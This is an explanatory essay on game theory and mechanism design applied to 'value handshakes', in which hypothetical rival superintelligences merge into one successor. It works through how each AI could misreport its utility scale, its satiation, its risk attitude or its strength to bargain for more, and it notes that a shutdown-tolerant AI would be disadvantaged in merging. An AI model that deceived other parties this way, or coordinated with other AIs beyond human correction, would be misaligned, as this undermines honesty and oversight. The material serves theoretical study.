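# Lying about values and strength before rival AIs merge their objectives

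## What it means to merge two AIs' objectives, and why each side might lie first

A value handshake is an agreement in which rival AIs replace themselves with one successor that pursues a mix of their goals, instead of fighting over whose goals prevail. The idea comes from online discussion of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and it remains a thought experiment. It concerns two systems that have different goals, control enough resources to fight a serious war, and can rewrite or replace themselves. They must first agree on how much weight the successor will give to each side's goals. That depends on each side's values and strength, which the other may be unable to see, so each has a reason to lie about them.

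### The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI

Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) illustrates the idea with a story. Humans build an AI, A, that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build another, B, that wants thumbtacks. When they meet, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and B has 40 per cent. If both know and agree on those odds, they can design a child AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix, and then both rewrite themselves as that AI. Alexander published this on April Fools' Day as one step in a half-joking argument for the existence of God. He gives it only a few paragraphs, but the case for merging doesn't depend on the rest of the post.

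A, the favourite, would give up two fifths of the universe because war is risky and wasteful even for the likely winner. A might lose and be wiped out. Even if it won, it would have used resources on weapons that it could have made into paperclips, and it might be so weakened that a third party destroys it. A losing superintelligence might also be able to ruin everything for everyone. Alexander's example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe. He adds that two superintelligences might both be able to predict who would win, in which case there is little point in fighting to find out.

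A peace treaty that gave each AI half the universe would also avoid all this. Alexander thinks a merger is better, partly because a single successor presents a united front to outsiders and partly because it can put every resource to its best use without haggling. Suppose one galaxy can yield 10 units of paperclips or 5 of thumbtacks, and another 5 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If the border leaves each AI with the galaxy better suited to the other's goal, each makes only 5 units of what it wants. A successor that owns both galaxies makes 10 of each.

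The proposal is ten years older. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the early superintelligence mailing list SL4, started from the two ways that firms can cooperate, trading and merging. Trade requires bargaining and contract enforcement, and firms miss some deals because one knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm pursue their own ends. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without agency costs by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions and handing it all their information and physical assets. Each would only need to check, during construction, that the new AI will optimise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and inferred that any society of AIs might end up merging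 voluntarily into one agent.

If that is right, the ability to merge is a competitive advantage. The later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes a problem this creates for AI safety. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with an AI that doesn't, so this safety feature would put it at a disadvantage.

### Adding utilities and multiplying gains

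A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The value of a gamble is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. If A's utility is the fraction of the universe that becomes paperclips, then half a universe of paperclips is worth 0.5 to A, and so is a coin toss between a universe full of paperclips and one with none. These numbers have no natural unit. Nash (1950) pointed out in *The Bargaining Problem* that multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it describes. A could multiply all its utilities by 1,000 and still make the same choices.

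The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they don't agree to merge. If that means a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Giving A 0.5 of the universe and B 0.4, with a tenth left unused, is inefficient because both would do better with 0.55 and 0.45. A 60-40 split of everything is efficient because making more paperclips would mean making fewer thumbtacks.

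Dai proposes a weighted-sum rule, in which the successor multiplies each side's reported utility by a number, its merger weight, and maximises the total. The obvious way to apply this to Alexander's story is to give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. An even split of the universe then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, a 60-40 split scores 0.52, and a universe of nothing but paperclips scores 0.6. The successor therefore makes only paperclips. B gets 0, less than the 0.32 it could expect from war, so it refuses to merge.

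The problem arises when utilities rise linearly with resources. If each side values each further share less, the successor produces a mix, in proportions that depend on how fast that value falls. With utilities equal to the square root of the share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 yield about 69 per cent paperclips; with logarithms they yield exactly 60. Alternatively, A and B could draw lots at 60-40 odds for whose goal the successor pursues, which is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, better than war for both. Dai ran into a version of this problem within weeks. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he describes the successor's objective as a "linear combination" of the two utilities. He considers two AIs that each need 60 per cent of the universe to get anything, and finds that the AI with the worse prospects would turn such a merger down.

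The reason to use a weighted sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell (2017) state in *Servant of Many Masters* for an agent that serves two principals. If the principals share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy for the agent maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. To see why, we can plot each available policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the agent can randomise between policies, the points fill a convex shape, and at any point on its outer edge we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting it. The slope of that line gives the weights. For our straight-line AIs, the whole edge is one straight segment, so every split, including 60-40, maximises the sum with equal weights, and A and B also need a tie-breaking rule. Apart from that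 rule, they only have to negotiate the weights, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) predicts that players who build a machine together will bargain over how much it prioritises each of them.

The Nash bargaining rule instead picks the outcome with the largest product of both sides' gains over the disagreement outcome. If war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, a split of 0.58 and 0.42 gives each side a gain of 0.1 over war, for a product of 0.01. The 60-40 split gives a slightly smaller product, 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0096.

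Nash gives an example in which adding gains and multiplying them lead to different trades. Bill and Jack have no money but can swap belongings. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack at 1, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. A successor that added their utilities with equal weights would therefore let Bill keep the ball, while one that used Nash's rule would give it to Jack.

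People who have thought about merging AIs disagree about which rule is right. *Gains from trade*, an essay on bargaining between agents of very unequal power, dismisses the product of utilities as making "no intrinsic sense at all" and recommends that agents put their utility functions on a common scale and add them. But the product has a practical advantage, because if A multiplies all its utilities by ten, every product also goes up tenfold and the same outcome wins. Rescaling can change which outcome has the highest sum, so adding utilities requires a common scale, and the most obvious source for one is what A and B say about themselves.

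### What the two sides must already know

Alexander's merger depends on both AIs being able to "know and agree on these odds", and he limits it to superintelligences "that trusted each other". The formal work makes similar assumptions. Nash supposes that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the agent (each knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on), and they call this assumption critical.

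The best merger depends on what each side believes. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob will share a cake that neither has seen. Half a cake is worth 20 to each and a whole one 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If their robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The best robot in effect settles a bet between them, and its priorities shift towards whoever predicted better. Averaging the beliefs can be worse than not merging at all. Dai imagines two AIs in front of a safe whose contents each values at 3. One try at the combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. The AIs have different guesses, and each is 90 per cent sure of its own, so each expects 2.7 from trying it. A successor that averaged their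 beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, making a try worth only 1.35, and would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

None of these arguments gives A or B a reason to tell the truth about its odds, goals or beliefs. They assume everyone already knows the truth. Dai's proposal has the same gap, though it is less obvious. The inspection that makes his merger easy compares the successor with the function A and B agreed on, not with what they actually want. A successor can therefore pass while optimising a function based on a lie. Catching the lie would require inspecting the code of an AI that already exists, which Dai regards as hard.

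### Types, reports and the revelation principle

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make joint decisions when the people involved hold private information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, lays out the vocabulary. A participant's type is its private information, so A's type is everything relevant that A knows about itself and B doesn't, such as its values, its strength or its cost of fighting. A report is what A claims its type to be. A rule is incentive compatible if no side gains by misreporting its type. In the strict version, honesty must be A's best choice whatever B does, while in the looser version it need only be best when A expects B to be honest. The participation constraint requires that each side expect at least as much from the merger as from refusing it. In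 the war above, that means at least 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B.

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a small example in which a fair-looking rule can reward lying. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $100 or $20 to the only buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Myerson calls the $0 seller and the $100 buyer weak, because they would accept more prices, and the other types strong. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, proposes the price halfway between. An honest weak seller gets $10 from a strong buyer and $50 from a weak one, or $30 on average. If he claims to be strong, he makes no sale to a strong buyer but gets $90 from a weak one, or $45 on average.

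The mediator can fix this by letting some good deals fail. Suppose that when exactly one of the two reports weakness, the deal goes through only five times in six, on terms that give the weak side $20 and let the strong side break even. A weak seller then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie, and a strong trader is just willing to take part. But one time in twelve, the mediator sends away two people who could both have gained. For A and B, the equivalent of a failed sale could be a war. The reports also have to be confidential, because a weak seller who knew beforehand that the buyer had admitted weakness would expect $66.67 from lying and only $50 from honesty.

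The revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, holds that any result rational participants would reach under any rule, even by lying, is also the result of some rule under which each does best by being honest. Suppose that under some merging rule A's best move is to overstate its strength by ten points. A new rule could take A's honest figure, add the ten points and then proceed as before. A would have no reason to lie under the new rule, because its honest figure already gets the increase it would have chosen. So to find out what A and B could achieve, it's enough to search the rules under which honesty is each side's best choice. If none of those rules reaches some outcome, no negotiation will reach it either, however many rounds of offers and counteroffers it includes.

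The principle has two limits. The same rule may have other, worse equilibria, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, and the principle doesn't guarantee that A and B will avoid them. It also relies on a mediator whom both sides trust to apply the rule as announced. Dai raised the same problem about a different proposal. He thought that minds unable to merge could instead each adopt a common utility function, verified by a trusted third party, but then asked who could be that third party once only two blocs remained.

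### What A could misstate

A's type has several parts, and a lie about one of them works differently from a lie about another.

A can misstate how much it cares. Utilities have no natural unit, so A can report its utilities on a larger scale without contradicting any choice B has seen it make. Whether this gets A a larger share of the universe depends on whether the merging rule adds the two AIs' utilities or multiplies their gains, and on what, if anything, fixes the scale.

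A can also lie about how much it values different shares of the resources. It might claim that a modest share would satisfy it almost fully, or that any share below some threshold is worthless to it, like the AIs in Dai's 60 per cent case. Either lie changes which compromise looks sensible, and it is far from obvious which would get A a better deal.

A might also lie about its strength, meaning its probability of winning a war, or its resolve, meaning its willingness to fight one, which depends on how little it would lose by fighting. If A persuades B that its odds of winning are 70 per cent rather than 60, war appears to leave A with 0.56 and B with 0.24, instead of 0.48 and 0.32. The Nash bargaining rule then raises A's share from 0.58 to 0.66. A gains 8 per cent of the universe by lying, and B has the same temptation. The political scientist James Fearon traced some wars between rational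 states to this kind of bluffing.

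## Exaggerating how much one cares when utilities are added together

The easiest lie is about the scale of A's utilities, since no choice A makes can contradict it. Reading A's code wouldn't expose the lie either, because A could multiply every utility in it by ten and behave exactly as before. An inflated report therefore isn't false in the ordinary sense, since there is no true scale to compare it with.

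Under a weighted-sum rule, exaggerating your utilities has the same effect as getting a larger merger weight. If A multiplies its utilities by ten, a weight of 0.6 on them is the same as a weight of 6 on the originals. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) makes the general point that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, even after we choose a utility function to represent each person. If A and B negotiate the weights first and report their utilities afterwards, exaggerated reports can undo the negotiated weights.

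Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share, and the weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If both report honestly, A gets about 69 per cent of the universe. If A multiplies its reported utility by ten, it gets 99.6 per cent. If B then does the same, A's share returns to 69 per cent, and A has a reason to multiply by a hundred. Whatever number B picks, A does better with a larger one, so the escalation has no end point.

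Only B's option to refuse limits how much A can exaggerate. In the war from the previous section, B has a 40 per cent chance of winning what is left after a fifth of everything is destroyed. On the square-root scale, that is worth about as much to B as getting 12.8 per cent of the universe for certain. If B can see the planned mix before it signs, A can exaggerate how much it cares by a factor of about 1.74 before B would rather fight. This raises A's share to 87 per cent and leaves B with almost none of the gain from avoiding the war.

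### A fixed budget of caring

The obvious remedy is to give both sides the same scale. Suppose the successor must settle three yes-or-no issues on which A and B disagree. Each side has one point to divide among the issues according to how much it cares about each, and each issue goes to whichever side reports the higher number. This maximises the sum of the reported utilities.

Suppose A's true intensities on three issues are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If both are honest, A wins issue 1 and B wins issues 2 and 3. A's payoff is 0.5 and B's is 0.9, for a total of 1.4. If A instead reports 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it still wins issue 1, because 0.2 beats B's 0.1, and it also wins issue 2. A's payoff rises to 0.8, B's falls to 0.5, and the total drops to 1.3. A had far more points on issue 1 than it needed, so it moved the spare ones to issue 2, where they changed the result.

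A can no longer exaggerate without limit, but it still gains by lying. It can't get more than 0.8 here, because winning all three issues would take more than one point.

A can tell this lie safely only if it knows that B's report will be below 0.2 on issue 1 and below 0.6 on issue 2. The table shows A's true payoff from honesty and from two lies, for three possible sets of B's values, when B is honest.

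| B's intensities | A is honest (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | A reports (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | A reports (0.55, 0.45, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| (0.25, 0.65, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If B cares a bit more about issue 1 than A thought, then with its original lie A loses issue 1, which it wanted most, and wins only issue 2. The lie also lowers the two sides' total utility, from 1.2 to 0.9 in the second row.

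The lie in the last column is more robust, because it takes points from issue 3, which A cares about least. It fails when B's claim on issue 2 is too high to beat and A could have won issue 3 by being honest. If A thinks that only the first and third rows are possible, this lie gains 0.3 in one and loses 0.2 in the other, so A should tell it if the chance of the gain is more than 40 per cent.

A might tell this lie even if it knew nothing about B. *The Walrasian rule is OM*, a paper on dividing goods through a market, uses the concept of an obvious manipulation, which Troyan and Morrill introduced in 2020. A lie is obvious if its best possible result beats the best possible result of honesty, or if its worst beats honesty's worst. An honest A could end up with only issue 3, worth 0.2, if B put 0.55 on issue 1 and 0.35 on issue 2. If A instead puts nothing on issue 3, it is sure to win at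 least one of the other two, because B has only one point in total and can't outbid A on both. A's worst case rises to 0.3, which makes the lie obvious, and its best case is 0.8 either way.

B can lie too. If B expects A to report 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it can report 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25 and win issues 2 and 3. A can then win issue 2 back by reporting 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15. If a coin toss settles ties, at least one side would want to change its report, whatever the two reports are.

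### Relative utilitarianism and the price of an extreme claim

In the example, losing every issue is worth 0 to each side and winning every issue is worth 1. The general rule, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is to rescale each utility function so that the person's worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then add. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. Börgers and Choo derive it from three conditions on how a planner trades one person's chance of their best outcome against another's. The trade-off must depend only on those two people's preferences, stay the same when preferences change only over options that everyone regards as equivalent to gambles over the others, and treat everybody alike. Their proof needs at least three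 people, so it doesn't cover a merger of two AIs. Treating everybody alike also means ignoring strength, although A and B could still multiply the rescaled utilities by unequal merger weights.

Rescaling means that A can raise its report on one issue only by lowering its reports on others. Without it, A could claim that losing issue 2 would be a million times worse than anything else on the table and get a veto without giving anything up. With rescaling, if A reports 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, it wins issue 2 but loses issue 1 to B, which reported only 0.1 for it. A's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the total payoff falls to 0.9. Any report above 0.4 would have won issue 2, so more than half of A's 0.9 report on that issue was wasted. An extreme claim makes sense only if A cares about little else, or if it can't tell how high B's report will be and losing would be terrible.

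A side may sometimes want to hide a real aversion. Suppose the possible outcomes include one that nobody wants, such as the destruction of the universe. A thinks this is much worse than losing to B, so on A's scale destruction is 0, losing is 0.8 and winning is 1. B thinks losing is as bad as destruction, so for B both are 0 and winning is 1. The sum is 1 if A wins and 1.8 if B wins. A loses because it fears destruction more than losing, even though neither side proposes destroying anything. If A claims that losing would be just as bad as destruction, A winning and B winning tie at 1. The size of this effect depends on which outcomes the two sides agree to count when they set the ends of the scale, so they will probably argue about that too. Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence on other options as necessary for comparing the strength of people's preferences, because in their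 view we can only tell how strongly someone prefers one thing to another by comparing both with further alternatives.

### When both sides lie as well as they can

Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, works out what can happen when every side, not just one, distorts its report as profitably as possible. The sides are dividing a stock of several goods. Each may report any utility function in which more is better and which is concave, meaning that further units never become more valuable than earlier ones. The rule then rescales the reports and adds them. Sobel proves that any constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium for the true utilities is a Nash equilibrium outcome of this game, meaning that some set of reports leads to that division and no side could do better by changing its own report alone.

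The market in this result is imaginary. Each good has a price, and both sides have the same income, enough to buy half of everything. Each side picks the bundle it truly likes best among those it can afford. If the two bundles together use up exactly what exists, the prices and the division form an equal-income competitive equilibrium. "Constrained" means that neither side may ask for more of a good than exists, a condition that Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, includes in the definition.

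We can apply this to the three issues if the successor can split an issue, for example by tossing a coin. Let the prices add up to 1, so that each side has 0.5 to spend. If each issue costs a third, A buys issue 1 and half of issue 2, and B buys issue 3 and the other half of issue 2. A's payoff is 0.65 and B's is 0.7. Other prices work too. If issues 1, 2 and 3 cost 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, A would like to buy five units of issue 1, but there is only one, so it spends the rest on issue 2 and leaves issue 3 to B. That is the division A got earlier by lying, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.5. If the prices are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is the same as when both sides are honest, and A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.9.

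To see why liars might end up in such a market, suppose B reports that any bundle costing 0.5, half of the total, would satisfy it completely, and that its utility drops by 0.02 for every 0.01 that its bundle falls short of that. Suppose A has a bundle that costs more than 0.5. A's reported utility can't exceed 1, so on average A's bundle adds less than 2 units of utility per unit of cost. Because A's report is concave, scaling the bundle down lowers A's reported utility by no more than that average rate. Moving resources back to B therefore always raises the sum until B has its half. Whatever A reports, it can't get a bundle that costs more than 0.5, and the best it can hope for is its favourite bundle at that price, which is what it would buy in the market. B faces the same limit if A makes the same kind of report at the same prices. Many divisions would satisfy both reports in full, so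 A and B also need a tie-breaking rule that selects the market division.

Lying need not destroy the gains from merging. If each side always wants more, an equal-income allocation is Pareto efficient by the true utilities. Anything A would like better costs more than A's income, and the same goes for B, so a change that both preferred would cost more than all the available goods together. Each side could also have bought half of every good, so neither does worse than under an even split. In the example, total utility can fall from 1.4 to 1.3, but no trade remains that both A and B would want to make.

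The same argument holds for unequal merger weights of 0.6 and 0.4 if the incomes are also 0.6 and 0.4. When utilities rose linearly, honest reports with these weights led B to refuse the merger. If A instead claims that 60 per cent of the universe would fully satisfy it, and B claims that 40 per cent would, the successor splits the universe 60-40. Both prefer this split to war, so the merger happens, but only because both lied.

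How reassuring this is depends on whether A and B would actually reach one of these outcomes. Sobel gives conditions under which no others are possible when neither side randomises its report. Kıbrıs finds that manipulation can produce inefficient results under bargaining rules that never leave a side worse off than having no deal. But if two sides may submit only linear reports, every equilibrium is a constrained market allocation. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had already shown this for a class of rules that includes Nash's. A planner could get this result by allowing only linear reports. With three or more sides, the guarantee needs a further assumption, for instance that everyone prefers having some of every good to having none of one.

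The outcome also depends on whether reported utilities must be concave. In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) lets two bargainers under Nash's rule claim non-concave utilities, arguing that someone willing to lie has no reason to stop at concave lies. Many divisions then become equilibria, and a side that can commit to its report first can choose among them. In other equilibria, the two sides claim too much for their reports to be reconciled, and a coin toss, which Gómez assumes as the fallback, gives everything to one side.

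Even with concave reports, the sides have to settle on the same prices, but A does best at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and B at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose each submits the report that goes with its own best prices. A then claims that half of the total, measured by B's true values, would satisfy it, and B claims the same using A's true values. The successor can satisfy both reports in full, but each side then gets at most 0.5 of what it really wants, no more than they could have got by tossing a coin for every issue. An equilibrium assumes that each side correctly predicts the other's report, which two AIs hiding their values from each other may not manage.

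If only one side lies, the honest side may lose less than we might expect. In the yes-or-no version of the example, an honest B facing an A that lies optimally gets 0.5, the same as in B's worst market outcome. Velez (2012), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem*, finds something similar for rules that divide indivisible objects and money so that nobody envies anyone else. An agent who expects the worst equilibrium loses nothing by committing to be sincere. But honesty is much riskier when the prize is divisible and the rule adds rescaled utilities with equal weights. If B truthfully reports that its utility rises in proportion to its share, A can claim that 98 per cent of the universe would satisfy A completely, and the successor will give A exactly that share.

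## Pretending to be easily satisfied or to want all or nothing

The claim that 98 per cent of the universe would satisfy A is a lie about the shape of its utility function, meaning how quickly its utility rises with its share of resources and where it stops rising. A can claim satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources satisfies fully or nearly so, or all-or-nothing preferences, which give no value to any share below a threshold. The first claim makes A seem easy to satisfy, while the second makes a compromise seem wasted on it. Which claim benefits A more depends on the merging rule.

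To compare the two lies, suppose that A and B must divide one resource of size 1 and that each truly values a share in proportion to its size. A gets x and B gets 1 − x. Each reports a utility function that runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both.

### Cheap to please

Suppose the successor maximises a weighted sum, with a merger weight of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If both are honest and A's share is x, the sum is 0.2x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 − 0.6x. Giving A any share lowers the sum, so B gets everything, as the heavier side did with the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

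Now A claims that a share s would satisfy it completely, and that its utility rises in a straight line until then. While A has less than s, each extra unit of the resource adds 0.2/s to the sum and takes away 0.8. The successor therefore gives A the full share s if 0.2/s exceeds 0.8, which is true when s is below 0.25. It gives A no more than s because A claims to have no use for more. A gets 0.24 if it claims that 0.24 would satisfy it, but again gets nothing if it claims 0.26, because each unit would then add only 0.77.

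No other lie does better against an honest B. The successor can always get a weighted sum of 0.8 by giving B everything. If it gives A a share x instead, the sum can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8(1 − x), because A's reported utility never goes above 1. The successor will therefore give A that share only if x is 0.25 or less. In general, A's share can't exceed A's weight divided by B's. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the lighter side can get almost two thirds of the universe from an honest opponent, about twice what the heavier side keeps.

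B can also pretend to be easily satisfied. If B claims that 0.9 would satisfy it, each unit it receives adds 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 to the sum, against 0.83 for an A that claims 0.24. The successor therefore satisfies B first, and A gets the remaining 0.1. A can then lower its claim to 0.22 and receive all of it, and B can respond by lowering its own claim. Once A claims 0.2 and B claims 0.8, neither has a reason to change its report. This is the market division that Sobel's result on weighted sums would lead us to expect.

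The successor could instead try to protect an honest A by considering only agreements that both sides prefer to disagreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of bargaining theory, notes that this restriction corrects a flaw in the sum of utilities, which does not depend on the disagreement outcome. But an honest A with a small weight then gets exactly what it could have got by refusing, so it still has an incentive to lie.

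Under the Nash bargaining rule, A loses about half of its share by telling the same lie. With honest reports, the successor maximises x(1 − x), where x is A's share, and so splits evenly. If A claims that 0.24 would satisfy it, the product becomes (x/0.24)(1 − x) up to 0.24. The product rises until that point and then falls, because A's reported utility stops growing while B's keeps shrinking, so A gets 0.24. In general, A gets exactly the share it claims would satisfy it if that is below one half, and still gets one half if it claims more.

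So the claim gets A 0.24 under both rules. It helps A under the weighted sum because A would get nothing there by being honest. Part of the difference comes from the weights, since the ordinary Nash rule treats the two sides alike. The survey also describes a weighted Nash rule, which raises each side's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. With powers of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for the other side, A gets 0.2 if it is honest and less if it pretends to be more easily satisfied.

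### All or nothing

A might instead claim that any share below 0.6 is worthless to it and that 0.6 is as good as everything. If the successor can only choose a fixed division, the Nash product is 0 whenever A's share x is below 0.6, because A's reported utility is 0. From 0.6 upwards, A's reported utility is 1, so the product equals B's share, 1 − x. The product is therefore largest at x = 0.6, which gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The same calculation works for other thresholds, so claiming a threshold of 0.9 would get A 0.9.

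Under the weighted sum with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A gets nothing by claiming a threshold of 0.6, because meeting it adds 0.2 to the sum and subtracts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A would have to claim a threshold below 0.25 to get anything, and that claim would work exactly as well as a claim to be easily satisfied.

The gain under Nash's rule also vanishes if the successor can use lotteries. Suppose it gives A 0.6 with probability p and otherwise gives B everything. A's reported utility is p. B gets 0.4 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so it expects 1 − 0.6p. The product, p(1 − 0.6p), is highest when 1 − 1.2p = 0, so p is 5/6. The product is then 5/12, or about 0.417, which is more than the 0.4 from giving A its 0.6 for certain. A's expected share is 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as if it had been honest, and B expects the other half.

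This holds for any threshold above one half, and for any other lie. If lotteries are possible and disagreement is worth nothing, Nash's rule gives each side at least half of the utility it reports for getting everything. Gómez credits Sobel with first seeing what this implies for bargainers who lie. Suppose a proposal gave B only 0.4 of its utility for getting everything. The successor could add a 1 per cent chance that B gets everything. That would lower A's reported utility by 1 per cent and raise B's from 0.4 to 0.406, or by 1.5 per cent, so the product would rise. A small enough chance would improve any proposal that leaves B with less than half. An honest B with linear utility can therefore expect at least half of the universe whatever A says, and A can expect at most the rest.

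The threshold claim hurts A under another well-known rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could hope for. With lotteries, the successor then sets A's reported utility, p, equal to B's, 1 − 0.6p. This makes p 0.625, so A's expected share is only 0.375. A does even worse by claiming to be satisfied with 0.24, since its share x must then satisfy x/0.24 = 1 − x, which makes x about 0.19. The table shows A's expected share under each rule when B is honest.

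| Merging rule | A is honest | A claims 0.24 would satisfy it | A claims anything below 0.6 is worthless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Nash, no lotteries | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Nash, with lotteries | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, with lotteries | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.375 |

The possibility of war changes the numbers, because A's claims about its preferences also affect how much a war appears to be worth to it. Take the war from the first section, which A wins with 60 per cent probability and which destroys a fifth of everything. Under Nash's rule, A gets 0.58 if both sides report honestly. Without lotteries, A can claim any threshold up to almost 0.68 and get it, since B expects only 0.32 from fighting. With lotteries, claiming a threshold of 0.6 lowers A's expected share to 0.52. The claim implies that winning 0.8 of the universe would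 serve A no better than winning 0.6, so its prospects in a war look equivalent to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the universe rather than 0.48. If A claims a threshold above 0.8, even victory looks worthless to it, and the rule gives it an expected share of 0.34, which is less than the 0.48 it would expect from fighting.

### Why it pays to look relaxed about risk

Economists usually describe these lies as claims about attitudes to risk. A side whose utility rises more and more slowly as its share grows is risk averse, so it prefers a guaranteed half of the universe to a coin toss for all of it. A side with linear utility is risk neutral and is indifferent between them. An all-or-nothing side with a threshold above one half prefers the coin toss, as risk lovers do. In a distortion game, each side chooses a utility function to report, and a bargaining rule then treats the reports as true.

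Kıbrıs's survey gives a small example. The European Union and a country that wants to join it are negotiating the tariff, from 0 to 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. The country wants it high, the Union wants it low, and both prefer any tariff to a breakdown. Each can declare that its utility is linear or the square root of its gain. The table shows the tariff that Nash's rule produces.

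| | Union declares linear utility | Union declares square-root utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country declares linear utility | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Country declares square-root utility | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The country gets a higher tariff by declaring linear utility, whatever the Union declares, and the Union also does better by declaring linear utility, whatever the country declares. Declaring linear utility is therefore a dominant strategy for each side. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved this for any division of a single good when both sides may report only concave functions. Both sides then claim to be risk neutral and split the good equally. For several goods, when everyone knows how each side ranks the possible bundles, Kannai (1977), in *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*, found that the best report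 is the least concave function that fits the ranking.

Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two reported utilities, so it keeps moving resources to A until the next small transfer would raise A's reported utility by the same percentage as it lowers B's. If A has a share x and reports linear utility, an extra 0.01 raises its reported utility by a fraction 0.01/x. If A instead reports a concave function that starts at 0, each extra gain is no larger than the average gain so far, so the percentage increase is the same or smaller. A linear report therefore gives the successor the strongest reason to add to A's share, whatever that share is and whatever B has reported. This means A doesn't need to know anything about B to choose its lie.

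That makes this lie much safer than the previous section's lie about spare points, but it works only if the sides disagree only about how much each gets. If there are several goods and the rankings are private too, neither side has a dominant report, as Kıbrıs notes, and the outcomes are again the market divisions from the previous section. Sobel's result covers Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule as well as Nash's. With one good, the two results agree because equal incomes buy equal halves.

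If A is risk averse, it should be careful about claiming to be exactly risk neutral. When both sides report linear utility and lotteries are possible, an even split and a coin toss for everything have the same Nash product, so the outcome depends on a tie-breaking rule. Suppose A's true utility is the square root of its share and the other side reports linear utility. Reporting honestly would get A a third of the universe, worth 0.58 to it. Claiming to be risk neutral would get it either a certain half, worth 0.71, or a coin toss, worth 0.5. A can avoid the coin toss by reporting a very slightly curved function, such as its share raised to the power 0.99, which gets it 49.7 per cent for certain.

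### What a lie about risk is really about

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, object that it is odd for attitudes to risk to affect a division that involves no risk. The economist Alvin Roth's answer is that each bargainer risks a breakdown because it can't be sure what the other will do, but they note that the model doesn't include this risk. They then use an alternative theory of choice in which an agent's attitude to risk depends on how it weighs probabilities, not on how it values larger shares. Under that theory, two risk-averse bargainers get the same division however risk averse they are. If both love risk, a bargainer that becomes more risk-loving gets a lower payoff. An AI that chose in this way would gain nothing by pretending to be bolder than it is.

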